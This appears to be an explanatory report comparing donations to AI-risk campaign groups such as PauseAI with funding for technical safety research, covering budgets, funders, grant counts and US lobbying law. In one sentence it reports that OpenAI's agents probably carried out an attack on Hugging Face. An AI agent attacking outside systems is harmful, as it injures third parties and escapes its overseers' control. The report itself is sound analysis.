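# Funding for AI-risk advocacy groups such as PauseAI, and how it differs from funding for technical safety research

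## Background: the groups, the funders and the kinds of work

AI-risk advocacy groups campaign for governments to restrict or halt development of the most advanced AI, because their members believe such systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. PauseAI, an international federation based in the Netherlands, is one of the best known. Like many of the non-profit institutes that study how to make AI safe, it relies on donations, but it receives far less. Its leaders say it ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years. Donors who worry about AI therefore argue over whether to give next to campaigners or to researchers.

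### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI (2024) proposes that every member state of the United Nations sign the treaty, which would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting large training runs (the computations that produce a model) and before releasing new models. They could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety.

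A system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Inspectors could enforce the limit by tracking the specialised chips that training needs, since very few companies make them. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would stay legal. The leading developers built systems more powerful than GPT-4 long ago, and PauseAI now refers more generally to advanced general-purpose AI.

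This demand leaves a need for safety research. Under the 2024 proposal, training could resume once somebody had worked out how to do it safely and under democratic control, and the safety part is a job for researchers. Donors still have to choose between research and advocacy, because each dollar can pay for only one, and the choice depends on what they think is missing. If the main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable system under human control, money should go to the people looking for a method. If it is a lack of political will, companies will race ahead whatever the researchers find, and money should go to people who can get governments to act. A donor may well believe both, and would then need to know how much of each kind of work existing funding already pays for.

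### How the groups began

The first well-known call for a pause in AI development was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that both campaigns and makes grants. The signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research".

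Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months later. PauseAI's *About Us* says he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. The *Fortune* journalist Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the letter inspired the group's name. FLI has since become its largest single funder. The first protest took place outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May 2023. PauseAI (2023) said it chose the venue because of Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, and asked governments, especially the European Union, to hold a summit on AI risk and to pause development. PauseAI's *Legal Information* records that the group became a Dutch charitable foundation on 13 February 2024.

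PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to research wild animal welfare, founded and runs it. In a comment from around late 2024 on the *PauseAI US* fundraising page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, she said the main reason for the separation was that her organisation lobbies and has to follow American lobbying law closely. At the time, Elmore had three full-time employees, including a lobbyist, who coordinated volunteers for protests and meetings with legislators. PauseAI had a larger online community and preferred to pay volunteers small stipends. Elmore saw PauseAI as an incubator for national organisations, including hers.

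Stop AI is a separate group, though both its founders had been active in PauseAI. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects, and Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out.

Maxime Fournes became CEO of PauseAI at the end of 2025. He is a former machine-learning engineer who joined the group in November 2023 and then led its French chapter, according to its early December newsletter, *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Meindertsma now chairs the board.

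### Five things that money can buy

A donor who worries about AI can fund more than campaigning and laboratory research. It helps to distinguish five kinds of work, each with an organisation that does it.

- Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work that aims to make AI systems safe or to measure how dangerous they are. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, tests how well the newest models can carry out long tasks without human help.
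- Policy research works out which rules or treaties would reduce the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, has designed a treaty of roughly the sort that PauseAI demands. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented the design: an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. He conceded that it would be hard to verify compliance.
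- Quiet policy work consists of briefings, drafting and expert advice for officials, without a public campaign. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advises government in this way on extreme risks.
- Public advocacy tries to move public opinion and to organise citizens so that governments act. PauseAI does this through protests, media appearances, letters and local groups. A gift to PauseAI pays for volunteer stipends, small grants to local projects, events, advertising and the running of chapters.
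- Election spending supports or opposes candidates. The best-funded example in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* stands on the industry's side. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that may spend without limit on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. By that December PauseAI was reporting talks about a committee to counter it.

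For most of its history, the AI safety community has kept to the first three. Transformer calls this the "inside game", in which people who feared the technology took jobs in AI companies, ministries and think tanks and tried to change things from there. Protest came later and remains controversial within the community.

The five kinds describe activities, and a single organisation can do several of them. PauseAI is a protest group, but its British chapter has also done quiet policy work. Before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, the chapter sent a memo to every member of Parliament and drafted some of the speeches, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. FLI funds both media campaigns and other charities. A donor who wants to fund only one kind of work has to check how an organisation spends its money, because its name may not show which kinds it does.

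### Three funders

Three institutions come up again and again in any discussion of who pays for all this.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Coefficient Giving's staff first choose causes and then look for the best grants within each. For goals that are hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, they say they set intermediate goals, compare grants by judgement and rank them (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organisation has no general objection to funding campaigns, and counts itself the earliest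 major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing in American cities.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Tallinn delegates much of the judgement to a panel of "recommenders" (twelve in 2025), who assess and debate the applications. Software then combines their scores, taking into account how much Tallinn trusts each recommender, and he can adjust the final sums. The 2025 round led to recommendations of $34.33 million, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives a planned total of $14 million to $28 million for the main round of 2026.

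FLI is funded largely by a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who has no say in its decisions. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. A board of five directors, including Tallinn, governs FLI, so he has a role in two of these three funders. FLI takes no money from AI companies.

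### Effective altruism and the next donation

Much of the debate over where the money should go takes place among effective altruists, who try to work out, with evidence and explicit reasoning, how money or working time can do the most good. Many of them concluded years ago that advanced AI was among the most serious dangers facing humanity, and the effective altruism movement supplied a good part of the early money and staff for AI safety. The movement's main online meeting place is the Effective Altruism Forum, where organisations publish their plans and other users criticise them in the comments. Forum users also vote in a Donation Election on which charities should share a pot of money. Elmore argued in the Forum post *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that a small political organisation, which many charitable funders will not support, gains more from modest gifts than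 a large established fund does.

Her argument relies on three tests that effective altruists use to compare causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how little philanthropic money the cause already attracts, because another dollar should go further where there is less, other things being equal. Tractability is how much additional progress philanthropic funding can contribute. Lead poisoning illustrates the tests. Lead kills about a million people a year, a toll similar to that of malaria or tuberculosis, yet until recently it drew only $10 million to $15 million a year from philanthropists, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. There were also cheap remedies. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted against lead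 in turmeric.

Coefficient Giving uses the tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability to compare whole causes. People who argue about PauseAI use them to compare work within a single cause. Importance is the same for a protest and a laboratory experiment, because both aim to prevent the same catastrophe. That leaves neglectedness, on which advocacy scores well almost by definition, and tractability, on which people disagree sharply.

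The test of neglectedness rests on an idea from economics, that the value of the next donation to a field (its marginal value) can differ greatly from the average value of past donations. Suppose, as an invented example, that research funders have paid for ten projects at $1 million each. They chose the best first, so the first project prevented 10 units of harm, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The total is 55 units for $10 million, an average of 5.5 per million. The best project they turned down would prevent half a unit. An advocacy group has received only $1 million, which prevented 4 units, and a second million would prevent 3 more. Research has the higher average, but a donor with $1 million to give today should fund the advocacy group, because the money would prevent 3 units of harm there and only half a unit in research.

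These numbers are made up to produce this result, and other numbers could give a different one. A new line of research might open and offer 6 units for the next million. The campaign might have nobody competent to spend a second million, or it might do harm by turning officials against the whole subject. If it did harm, its lack of funding would suggest that other donors had looked at it and sensibly declined to give. Returns can also rise before they fall, since a group of volunteers may achieve little until it can pay its first organiser. The effect of a gift also depends on what other donors would do. If a large foundation was about to give the campaign its second million anyway, the small donor's gift frees the foundation's money, and the gift's real effect is whatever the foundation funds instead.

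SFF's recommenders enter a marginal utility function for each applicant, specifying how valuable each further sum would be to that applicant. They can therefore rate a group's first $100,000 as much more valuable than its fifth $100,000.

Elmore reasoned in the same terms when a donor on Manifund asked how the two PauseAIs differed. She wanted both to be fully funded, but "on the margin" she recommended her own, because the leading AI companies are mostly American and the US government has the most power over them. She also thought PauseAI US was better run, though she admitted she was biased. One of her complaints was that PauseAI had no full-time employees and Meindertsma was running it alongside his own company. Fournes took over about a year later.

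## Who gives to PauseAI and similar groups, and why

In June 2026 PauseAI had a newly professional leadership team and enough money for another four months. Its CEO and a co-author asked the AI safety community for between $300,000 and $3.5 million a year. Their appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (Da Rui and Fournes), put the group's total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000 and described it as "bottlenecked on funding", with new volunteers arriving faster than it could take them in.

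### PauseAI's income and spending

Over three years, $600,000 is $200,000 a year for a federation with groups in more than fifteen countries. PauseAI managed on so little because it paid hardly anyone. Fournes worked for it full time without pay for two years, mostly building up the French chapter. PauseAI says the foundation's board members still receive only their expenses. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps found local groups, travelling to each new city to hand out flyers and run the first event. Donations paid for two contractors, who helped put on the first PauseCon, a training conference for volunteers, in 2025.

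PauseAI says supporters can give by bank transfer, through PayPal or by buying merchandise, and the foundation also applies for grants. It publishes a list of donors and the amounts they gave. A secondary copy of that list shows receipts of about €715,000, including €422,961 from FLI in 2025. If the copy is accurate, FLI's money that year made up 59% of everything PauseAI had received, but was less than 2% of what FLI gave to other charities in the same year.

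At recent exchange rates, €715,000 is roughly $800,000, so PauseAI appears to have taken in about $200,000 more than it spent. Most of the gap probably arose because FLI's money arrived in 2025, while PauseAI hired its executive team and several country organisers only after Fournes took over at the end of that year. A $200,000 surplus would also fit the forecast in the appeal. If PauseAI had that much in June 2026 and expected to run out in October, it was spending about $50,000 a month, three times its average since 2023.

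The two totals may not cover the same things, though. The Dutch foundation has existed only since February 2024, so its accounts cannot include the group's first nine months. Some chapters also have their own money. PauseAI France, for example, has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. Da Rui and Fournes do not say whether their $600,000 includes what chapters raise. If it doesn't, the movement as a whole has cost more than that.

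Some support comes in forms other than donations. An older PauseAI roadmap lists a Google Ads grant of $10,000 a month among the group's achievements. Over a full year, that would provide $120,000 in free advertising, more than half of PauseAI's average annual budget. Google is the parent company of one of the AI laboratories PauseAI protests against, but it offers such grants to non-profits generally, so the grant is not evidence that it favours a pause.

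### What more money would buy

Da Rui and Fournes offered donors three budgets.

| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | Survival: the executive team and two PauseCons a year, at their present size |
| About $1 million | An operations director, two regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser; bigger PauseCons; seed money for new chapters, with a focus on Asia |
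| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU, a content team and a chief of staff; the first paid campaigns; roughly ten times as much money for chapters |

Even PauseAI's survival budget is 50% higher than its average past spending, because the organisation now has salaries to pay. The middle budget includes a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing".

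The older roadmap contains funding scenarios from a time when PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank and volunteers did almost all the work. With no new money, the group planned to hire an organising director and spend the rest on small grants to volunteers' projects, which had already received more than €40,000. With €200,000, it would have added a social media director, a video maker and a web designer. With €600,000, it would also have hired directors for campaigns, press and policy, and €1.2 million or more would have paid for national chapters and a public relations agency.

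By 2026, regional organisers had moved ahead of the content team and paid campaigns, which appear only in the largest budget. This fits how Fournes and da Rui want the movement to grow. They cite research on social movements which found that people mostly join through someone they already trust, and they want each organiser to train others. Advertising does little to build that trust or train organisers. Both plans include a policy director, so PauseAI apparently still hadn't found the money for one.

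Fournes wrote that he was more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years if it had ten times the resources. Ten times the past average would be about $2 million a year. He did not say how large the movement would have to be, so the forecast can't be checked, and he has an interest in donors believing it. He and da Rui were more cautious about the group's record. They noted that chapters had delivered the most visible results of early 2026, largely from plans made before the new leadership took over, and that the benefit of the reorganisation was "not yet traceable".

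It remains unclear how PauseAI got through October 2026. The foundation's first accounts run from February 2024 to the end of 2025, so they stop ten months before then. The board promised to publish those accounts within six months of the year's end, and on the same timetable the 2026 accounts would appear by mid-2027. PauseAI also says that it does not hold more capital than its planned activities reasonably require, which is normal for a charity but leaves little in reserve when a large grant ends.

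### PauseAI US and the European chapters

PauseAI US raises its money separately. SFF had made small grants to it in earlier years but gave it nothing in the main 2024 round. Elmore turned to the public, through the fundraising page on Manifund and a request for votes in the Effective Altruism Forum's Donation Election. Losing an expected grant is harder on a group like hers, which pays salaries, than on one that relies on volunteers.

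The result of that round doesn't show whether the recommenders thought little of protest as a method or thought well of it but preferred other applicants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an SFF recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many of the good ones were outgrowing what SFF could give them. He put in well over the required hours and still could not investigate every promising application seriously, so he relied on rules of thumb.

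Relations between PauseAI and PauseAI US then got worse. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *Open Thread 451* that the groups had recently "split acrimoniously". He took PauseAI's side. He suggested that Americans ask PauseAI about its progress in expanding into the United States, join PauseAI US and tolerate its flaws, or try a smaller group called StopTheRace. Americans who want to fund a pause campaign therefore have to take a view on a dispute that is hard to judge from outside. If PauseAI expands into the United States, the two groups will be asking many of the same people for money.

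PauseAI UK runs on about £100,000 a year. Sixty policymakers signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and *Time* magazine covered it. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest to date. Groups that campaign against present-day harms from AI helped to organise the march, so not everyone there can be counted as a PauseAI supporter.

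The French chapter is the only one that da Rui and Fournes call self-sustaining. It has fee-paying members and staff, and has launched ten new local groups since December 2025. A chapter funded by many small subscriptions can survive the loss of any one donor, which the international organisation could not do in 2026. But the French chapter's base is still modest, at about a hundred members.

### Other campaign groups

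PauseAI's budget is not directly comparable with those of ControlAI and MIRI, although they are the obvious organisations to compare it with. Da Rui and Fournes class ControlAI and MIRI as policy organisations, which brief politicians and draft proposals. MIRI also has a long history as a research institute. People may give to it for the research, the treaty design or the public campaign, so its total income does not show how much they would give for the campaign alone.

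MIRI's campaign has asked for signatures as well as money. It has promised to hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up, which is more than 300 times the turnout in London. Under this arrangement, known as an assurance contract, signing is free and nobody has to travel unless the crowd is certain to be large.

The smaller groups are harder to compare because most of the information about them comes from the groups themselves. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, gathered them into one list in November 2026 with the help of an anonymous co-author. Most of the organisations wrote their own entries, and nobody had independently checked the claims. Gates warned that inclusion was not an endorsement. The list is useful for finding out which groups exist and what they want to do, but as evidence of what they have achieved or how well they spend money,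 it deserves about as much trust as a grant application.

The same caution applies to most of the figures above, since PauseAI reported its own budget, turnout and membership. The donor list is better evidence because a funder could contradict a false entry.

Gates also thought grassroots groups had been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, including both charities and lobbying organisations. Gates arguably considers them the most underfunded part of the field, given how urgent and promising their work is. This opinion is informed, but Gates has a stake in the question, having worked full time in grassroots advocacy and founded a group called Humans in Control. Gates also described many of the views in the post as lightly held.

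### Why people give

Most public arguments for funding these groups come from people who are asking for money or advising others on where to give. Four reasons come up repeatedly.

The groups cost little to run, and they look like a bargain to a donor used to the price of professional lobbying. Da Rui and Fournes invite readers to compare the groups' budget with a long list of activities. In early 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended, and a PauseCon in Brussels for about eighty people from fifteen countries. A joint campaign by twelve chapters around a summit in India produced thousands of emails to politicians. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a statement.

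The list is hard to price, though, because Da Rui and Fournes do not give the cost of any single item, and the largest input, volunteers' time, was free. A new donation would go mostly on salaries for work that Fournes and others used to do for nothing, so the next conference or campaign may cost more than the last one did. The low average cost in the past therefore doesn't show whether a new donation would be worthwhile. It could still be worthwhile if paid organisers bring in many more volunteers, which is PauseAI's plan.

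The most influential argument among effective altruists is that large funders neglect these groups. Benjamin Todd, an SFF recommender in the 2024 round, made a general version of this argument that December in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024). He wrote that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT and that funding had not kept up. More than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, which had recently stopped funding several categories of work. Todd gave Republican-leaning think tanks as one example. When one foundation provides most of the money, work it declines to fund is likely to be underfunded, however good it is, and other donors can look there for cost-effective grants.

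Alexander drew a narrower conclusion two years later. He told readers that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered", and that small donors were needed mainly by partisan organisations and candidates, who cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money. Gates disagreed, at least about grassroots work, which he said nobody was covering and few people knew was neglected. Both claims could be true if campaigning isn't one of the obvious things. But a reader who took Alexander's advice would probably donate to a candidate and give PauseAI time rather than money.

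Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that neglect is not the only consideration. They list "crowding out" among the ways their organisation could fail, meaning it might absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. They say they try to attract donors who would not otherwise support AI safety, and that they would monitor whether their money came from the same pool as other valuable work. A gift from a worried parent who has never heard of alignment research takes no money from that research, but a grant from FLI might, since FLI could have given the money to another group.

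Donors who believe in short timelines, meaning that dangerously capable AI may be only a few years away, want to give at once. Gates thinks there is probably little time left to slow AI down and that new money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Da Rui and Fournes say that a gift is worth most now, because the organisation must already exist when an event creates a chance for political change. They compare this chance to a sudden surge of public participation that only a prepared movement can use.

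Short timelines also weaken the case for funding these groups. Da Rui and Fournes name the difficulty of building a powerful enough movement in time as one of the strongest objections to their work, and they talk of reaching critical mass in two to three years. Gates concedes that grassroots work, moving money and turning money into results all take time. A donor who expects the decisive moment within months should doubt that an organiser hired now will make much difference, so the case for giving is easier to make to someone who expects a few more years.

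Donors who distrust the AI companies have a reason to prefer campaigners, who don't need the companies' cooperation. Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer he had learned from years in climate politics that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative." He complained that some people in AI safety still sorted the leading companies into good and bad, when all of them were in the same race. De Simone was speaking as an organiser, so his remarks are better evidence of what the group offers such donors than of how many there are.

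The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the biggest funder, probably supports PauseAI because a grant pays other people to keep making a demand similar to the one in the open letter FLI published in 2023. FLI is also free to back a group that makes enemies in the AI industry, because it takes no money from AI companies and has a stable income from an endowment. It says the endowment is part of Buterin's 2021 gift, which it describes as unconditional. These reasons are inferred from FLI's positions and finances, and FLI may have considered other things when it chose PauseAI.

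### Attention came more easily than money

Low costs, neglect, short timelines and distrust were already reasons to give before the summer of 2026, but more people began paying attention to AI risk that summer. OpenAI reported that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

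Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* collects evidence of a large effect on public interest. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. He also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In another national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle to get meetings with members of Congress. When he went to Washington to see one member, about six came through the room with urgent questions.

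This interest may be shallow. In the same polling, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters even after the jump, about level with crime. Mowshowitz himself doubted that the full shift in opinion would remain after adjusting for how little most people think about AI. People who tell pollsters that AI should slow down may never consider donating to that cause.

PauseAI already had this problem before the summer. About two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer, or roughly 2,400 a year. If each had given $125, their donations would have covered the whole survival budget without any grants. This estimate is crude, since plenty of volunteers already give something more valuable than $125, and many applicants never become active. But it shows that the shortfall was small relative to the interest the group attracted.

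Some of that interest comes from people who do not share the founders' main concern. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. They may march and write letters but see no reason to fund a campaign for an international treaty.

Press coverage costs a group very little and can make it look larger and richer than it is. A reader who has seen PauseAI's placards in the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian* could easily assume the group already has funders.

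Large funders were also moving quickly in those months, though not necessarily to fund campaigners. In the same post that recommended getting involved with PauseAI, Alexander announced that Coefficient Giving was inviting founders to start new AI safety projects, with up to $2 million to develop an idea in technical safety or the infrastructure around it. One such award could be more than three times PauseAI's total budget since 2023.

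Campaign groups like PauseAI attract attention more easily than money. The incidents of 2026 may have brought in donations that will appear in later accounts, but the clearest evidence so far is of polls, meetings and volunteers. In late November, more than two months after Coxon's resignation, Gates still described grassroots groups as very underfunded. Gates also worried that groups that are always short of money may get used to thinking small and hold back when they have the chance to do something ambitious.

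## How a gift to advocacy differs from a gift to technical research

FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. That is over fifty times what PauseAI says it spent in its first three years. Published comparisons often exaggerate the gap between research and advocacy funding by treating several years' money as one year's or by counting training and policy work as research.

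### Four large grants, checked

People who argue that research already has enough money tend to cite the same four recipients. Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be trying to deceive their users, reportedly got $36.6 million. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reportedly got nearly $40 million. The other two are FAR.AI and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and got $25.6 million.

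*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the organisation's main supporters. Most of the money came from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies an entry in Coefficient Giving's grants database, lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, starting in September 2025. That is about $9.6 million a year, and it pays for a governance team as well as technical researchers.

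BlueDot's figure is also correct and also covers three years. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Coefficient Giving distributes, records a grant of $25,649,888 for general support, or about $8.5 million a year. Good Ventures describes BlueDot's mission as building a workforce and lists the grant under capacity building. Some of the people BlueDot trains may go on to work in policy or even campaigning, so it is hard to count the whole grant as research funding.

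The reported totals for MATS and Redwood are less well supported. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* lists $2,321,550 in March 2025 to extend the projects of one group of trainees, which is a small part of the reported sum. For Redwood, Good Ventures records $1.1 million for work with outside researchers. Both totals may well be genuine, but they haven't been confirmed as the FAR.AI and BlueDot grants have, so a donor shouldn't rely heavily on them.

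Even the smaller grants in this field are large for a campaign group. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* includes $954,911 for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training camps. That is more than PauseAI spent in total from 2023 to mid-2026.

### How the field's money divides

Nobody seems to publish a reliable total that separates technical research, policy work and public advocacy, but the largest funder's records allow a rough estimate. The FAR.AI and BlueDot grants total $54.3 million. Coefficient Giving also budgeted roughly $40 million for a 2025 call for technical safety research across 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Together, these come to about $94 million for research and training, excluding MATS, Redwood and other recipients.

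The same funder gives much less to policy work. Five policy grants with amounts listed in its records total about $7.6 million, and at least three others were worth more than $1 million each. Because the totals for both research and policy are incomplete, and some of the policy grants may date from other years, they support only a rough estimate that this funder gives research and training around ten times as much as policy work.

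The ratio is more extreme for public advocacy. FAR.AI and BlueDot together receive about $18 million a year from Coefficient Giving, while PauseAI has spent an average of less than $200,000 a year. This compares two research and training organisations with one campaign group, so it does not give the split for the whole field. ControlAI and MIRI have bigger budgets than PauseAI, but how much of their spending counts as public advocacy depends on how the term is defined.

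Research also has sources of money that campaigners cannot expect to get. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a global grant programme, the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, with a first batch of 60 projects. AI companies also pay for safety research, through their own teams and joint funds. A government is unlikely to set up a similar programme for people who want to protest at its parliament, and a company that hopes to release a more powerful model has little reason to pay for a campaign against that release.

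### Three policy grants out of 158

On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, supporters of political giving counted 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 under its programme on advanced AI, and found only three for policy work. These went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good. The Training for Good grant was for a European technology policy fellowship, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed it at $461,069.

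The count was too low because it came from a search for the word "policy", which misses grants without that word in their titles. Another Forum user soon named five more recipients: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, an Oxford governance programme and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists $2,995,207 for GovAI in February 2025. Open Philanthropy filed its $2.32 million grant to Global Shield under AI risk, and the grant's title includes the word "advocacy". There may be other missing recipients. Open Philanthropy also lists $1.6 million for SeedAI, which works on AI policy in Washington, and about $240,000 for a project on controlling exports of AI chips, but the dates of those two awards are unclear.

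The corrected count is eight grants out of 158, or 5%, up from 2% in the original count but still small. The share of grants is a poor measure anyway, because one award to FAR.AI was worth more than five times the awards to GovAI and Global Shield combined.

Some groups are also hard to classify as research or advocacy, and more searching would not settle the question. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* reports that Palisade received $2,123,463 in 2025 and describes its work as studying what AI systems can do, including hacking and deception. At least one experienced donor on the Forum counts Palisade as an advocacy group because it uses its demonstrations to persuade people of the danger. Both classifications are reasonable, but if the donor is right, Coefficient Giving has been funding a kind of public advocacy for some time.

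In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a field that concentrated on technical research until ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023, then moved much of its attention to policy. Open Philanthropy quickly increased its policy grants at that point. Campos and Schiff also note that some people turned to public activism in those months, including the campaign for a pause. The policy grants above went to think tanks, fellowships and expert groups, which suggests that the large funders moved into policy more readily than into public activism.

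The corrected count weakens the claim that funders ignore policy. It barely affects the claim that they ignore groups like PauseAI, because none of the grants the search missed went to an organisation that holds protests for a pause.

### $310,000 against $100 million

The second half of the Forum comparison concerned lobbying, which means trying to influence particular laws by talking to the people who write them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the best-known safety groups in Washington, spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million, about 340 times as much.

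This overstates the imbalance on AI, because companies such as Meta, Amazon and Google also lobby on tax, competition law, privacy, trade and government contracts. Under American disclosure rules, a company or lobbying firm reports a total for each quarter and lists the subjects it raised, but it does not have to divide the money among them, so the reports don't show how much went on AI. Another popular figure, the almost $92 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in the first nine months of 2025, has the same problem, because it probably includes fees from clients for whom AI was one topic among many.

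Companies whose business is mostly AI make a better comparison. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $260,000 two years earlier. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced models, spent $4.95 million. Together they spent about 26 times as much as the Action Fund.

Even that comparison includes two companies but only one safety group. Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI also talk to legislators, PauseAI US employs a lobbyist, and Public First Action, an advocacy group that backs AI safeguards, has $20 million from Anthropic, far more than any of the others has. Official lobbying totals also leave out most of what groups spend on getting citizens to write to their representatives, which is a large part of what PauseAI US does. A fair ratio would therefore be well below 340 to one and perhaps below 26 to one, but the two sides would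 still be clearly unequal.

A donor persuaded by the industry's spending on lobbying has a reason to fund more lobbyists. Whether marches and local groups would also help is a separate question.

### What American law allows

An American donor can support political work through three kinds of organisation.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social-welfare group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Allowed up to a limit | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Rare, since it exists to influence elections |
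| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, if it is not the main activity | Unlimited, but independent of the candidates |
| Tax deduction for the donor | Yes | No | No |
| Public naming of donors | Usually not required | Usually not required | Required |

Charities can lobby more than many donors think. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, which is a vague standard. Most charities can instead choose a lobbying spending limit based on their yearly budget: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, and smaller shares after that, up to a maximum of $1 million.

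A charity with a budget of $600,000, for instance, could spend up to $115,000 a year on lobbying. It could spend no more than a quarter of that, $28,750, on what the tax rules call grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press for or against a particular law. For a small campaign group, $115,000 is enough to employ a lobbyist. The limits matter much more to a large organisation, because the $1 million ceiling applies whatever its budget.

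Much of what a pause group does isn't lobbying under these rules, because lobbying has to concern specific legislation. A protest outside an AI company, a leaflet about extinction risk or a training weekend for volunteers normally falls outside the definition. The tax regulations would treat the treaty that PauseAI wants as legislation only once the president's representatives begin negotiating it with other countries.

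PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), as are MIRI and Palisade. An advocacy group is therefore not necessarily a 501(c)(4), although people who advise donors often use one term as shorthand for the other. A gift to PauseAI US is tax-deductible on the same terms as a gift to FAR.AI, but PauseAI US can't endorse a candidate or spend most of its budget on lobbyists.

A donor who wants to pay for those things needs one of the other two forms. A 501(c)(4) can lobby all year and, within limits, take part in elections. A super PAC can spend freely on elections but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the report may name the group but not its funders. Foreigners cannot give to super PACs unless they are permanent US residents.

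### Why foundations and donor-advised funds hold back

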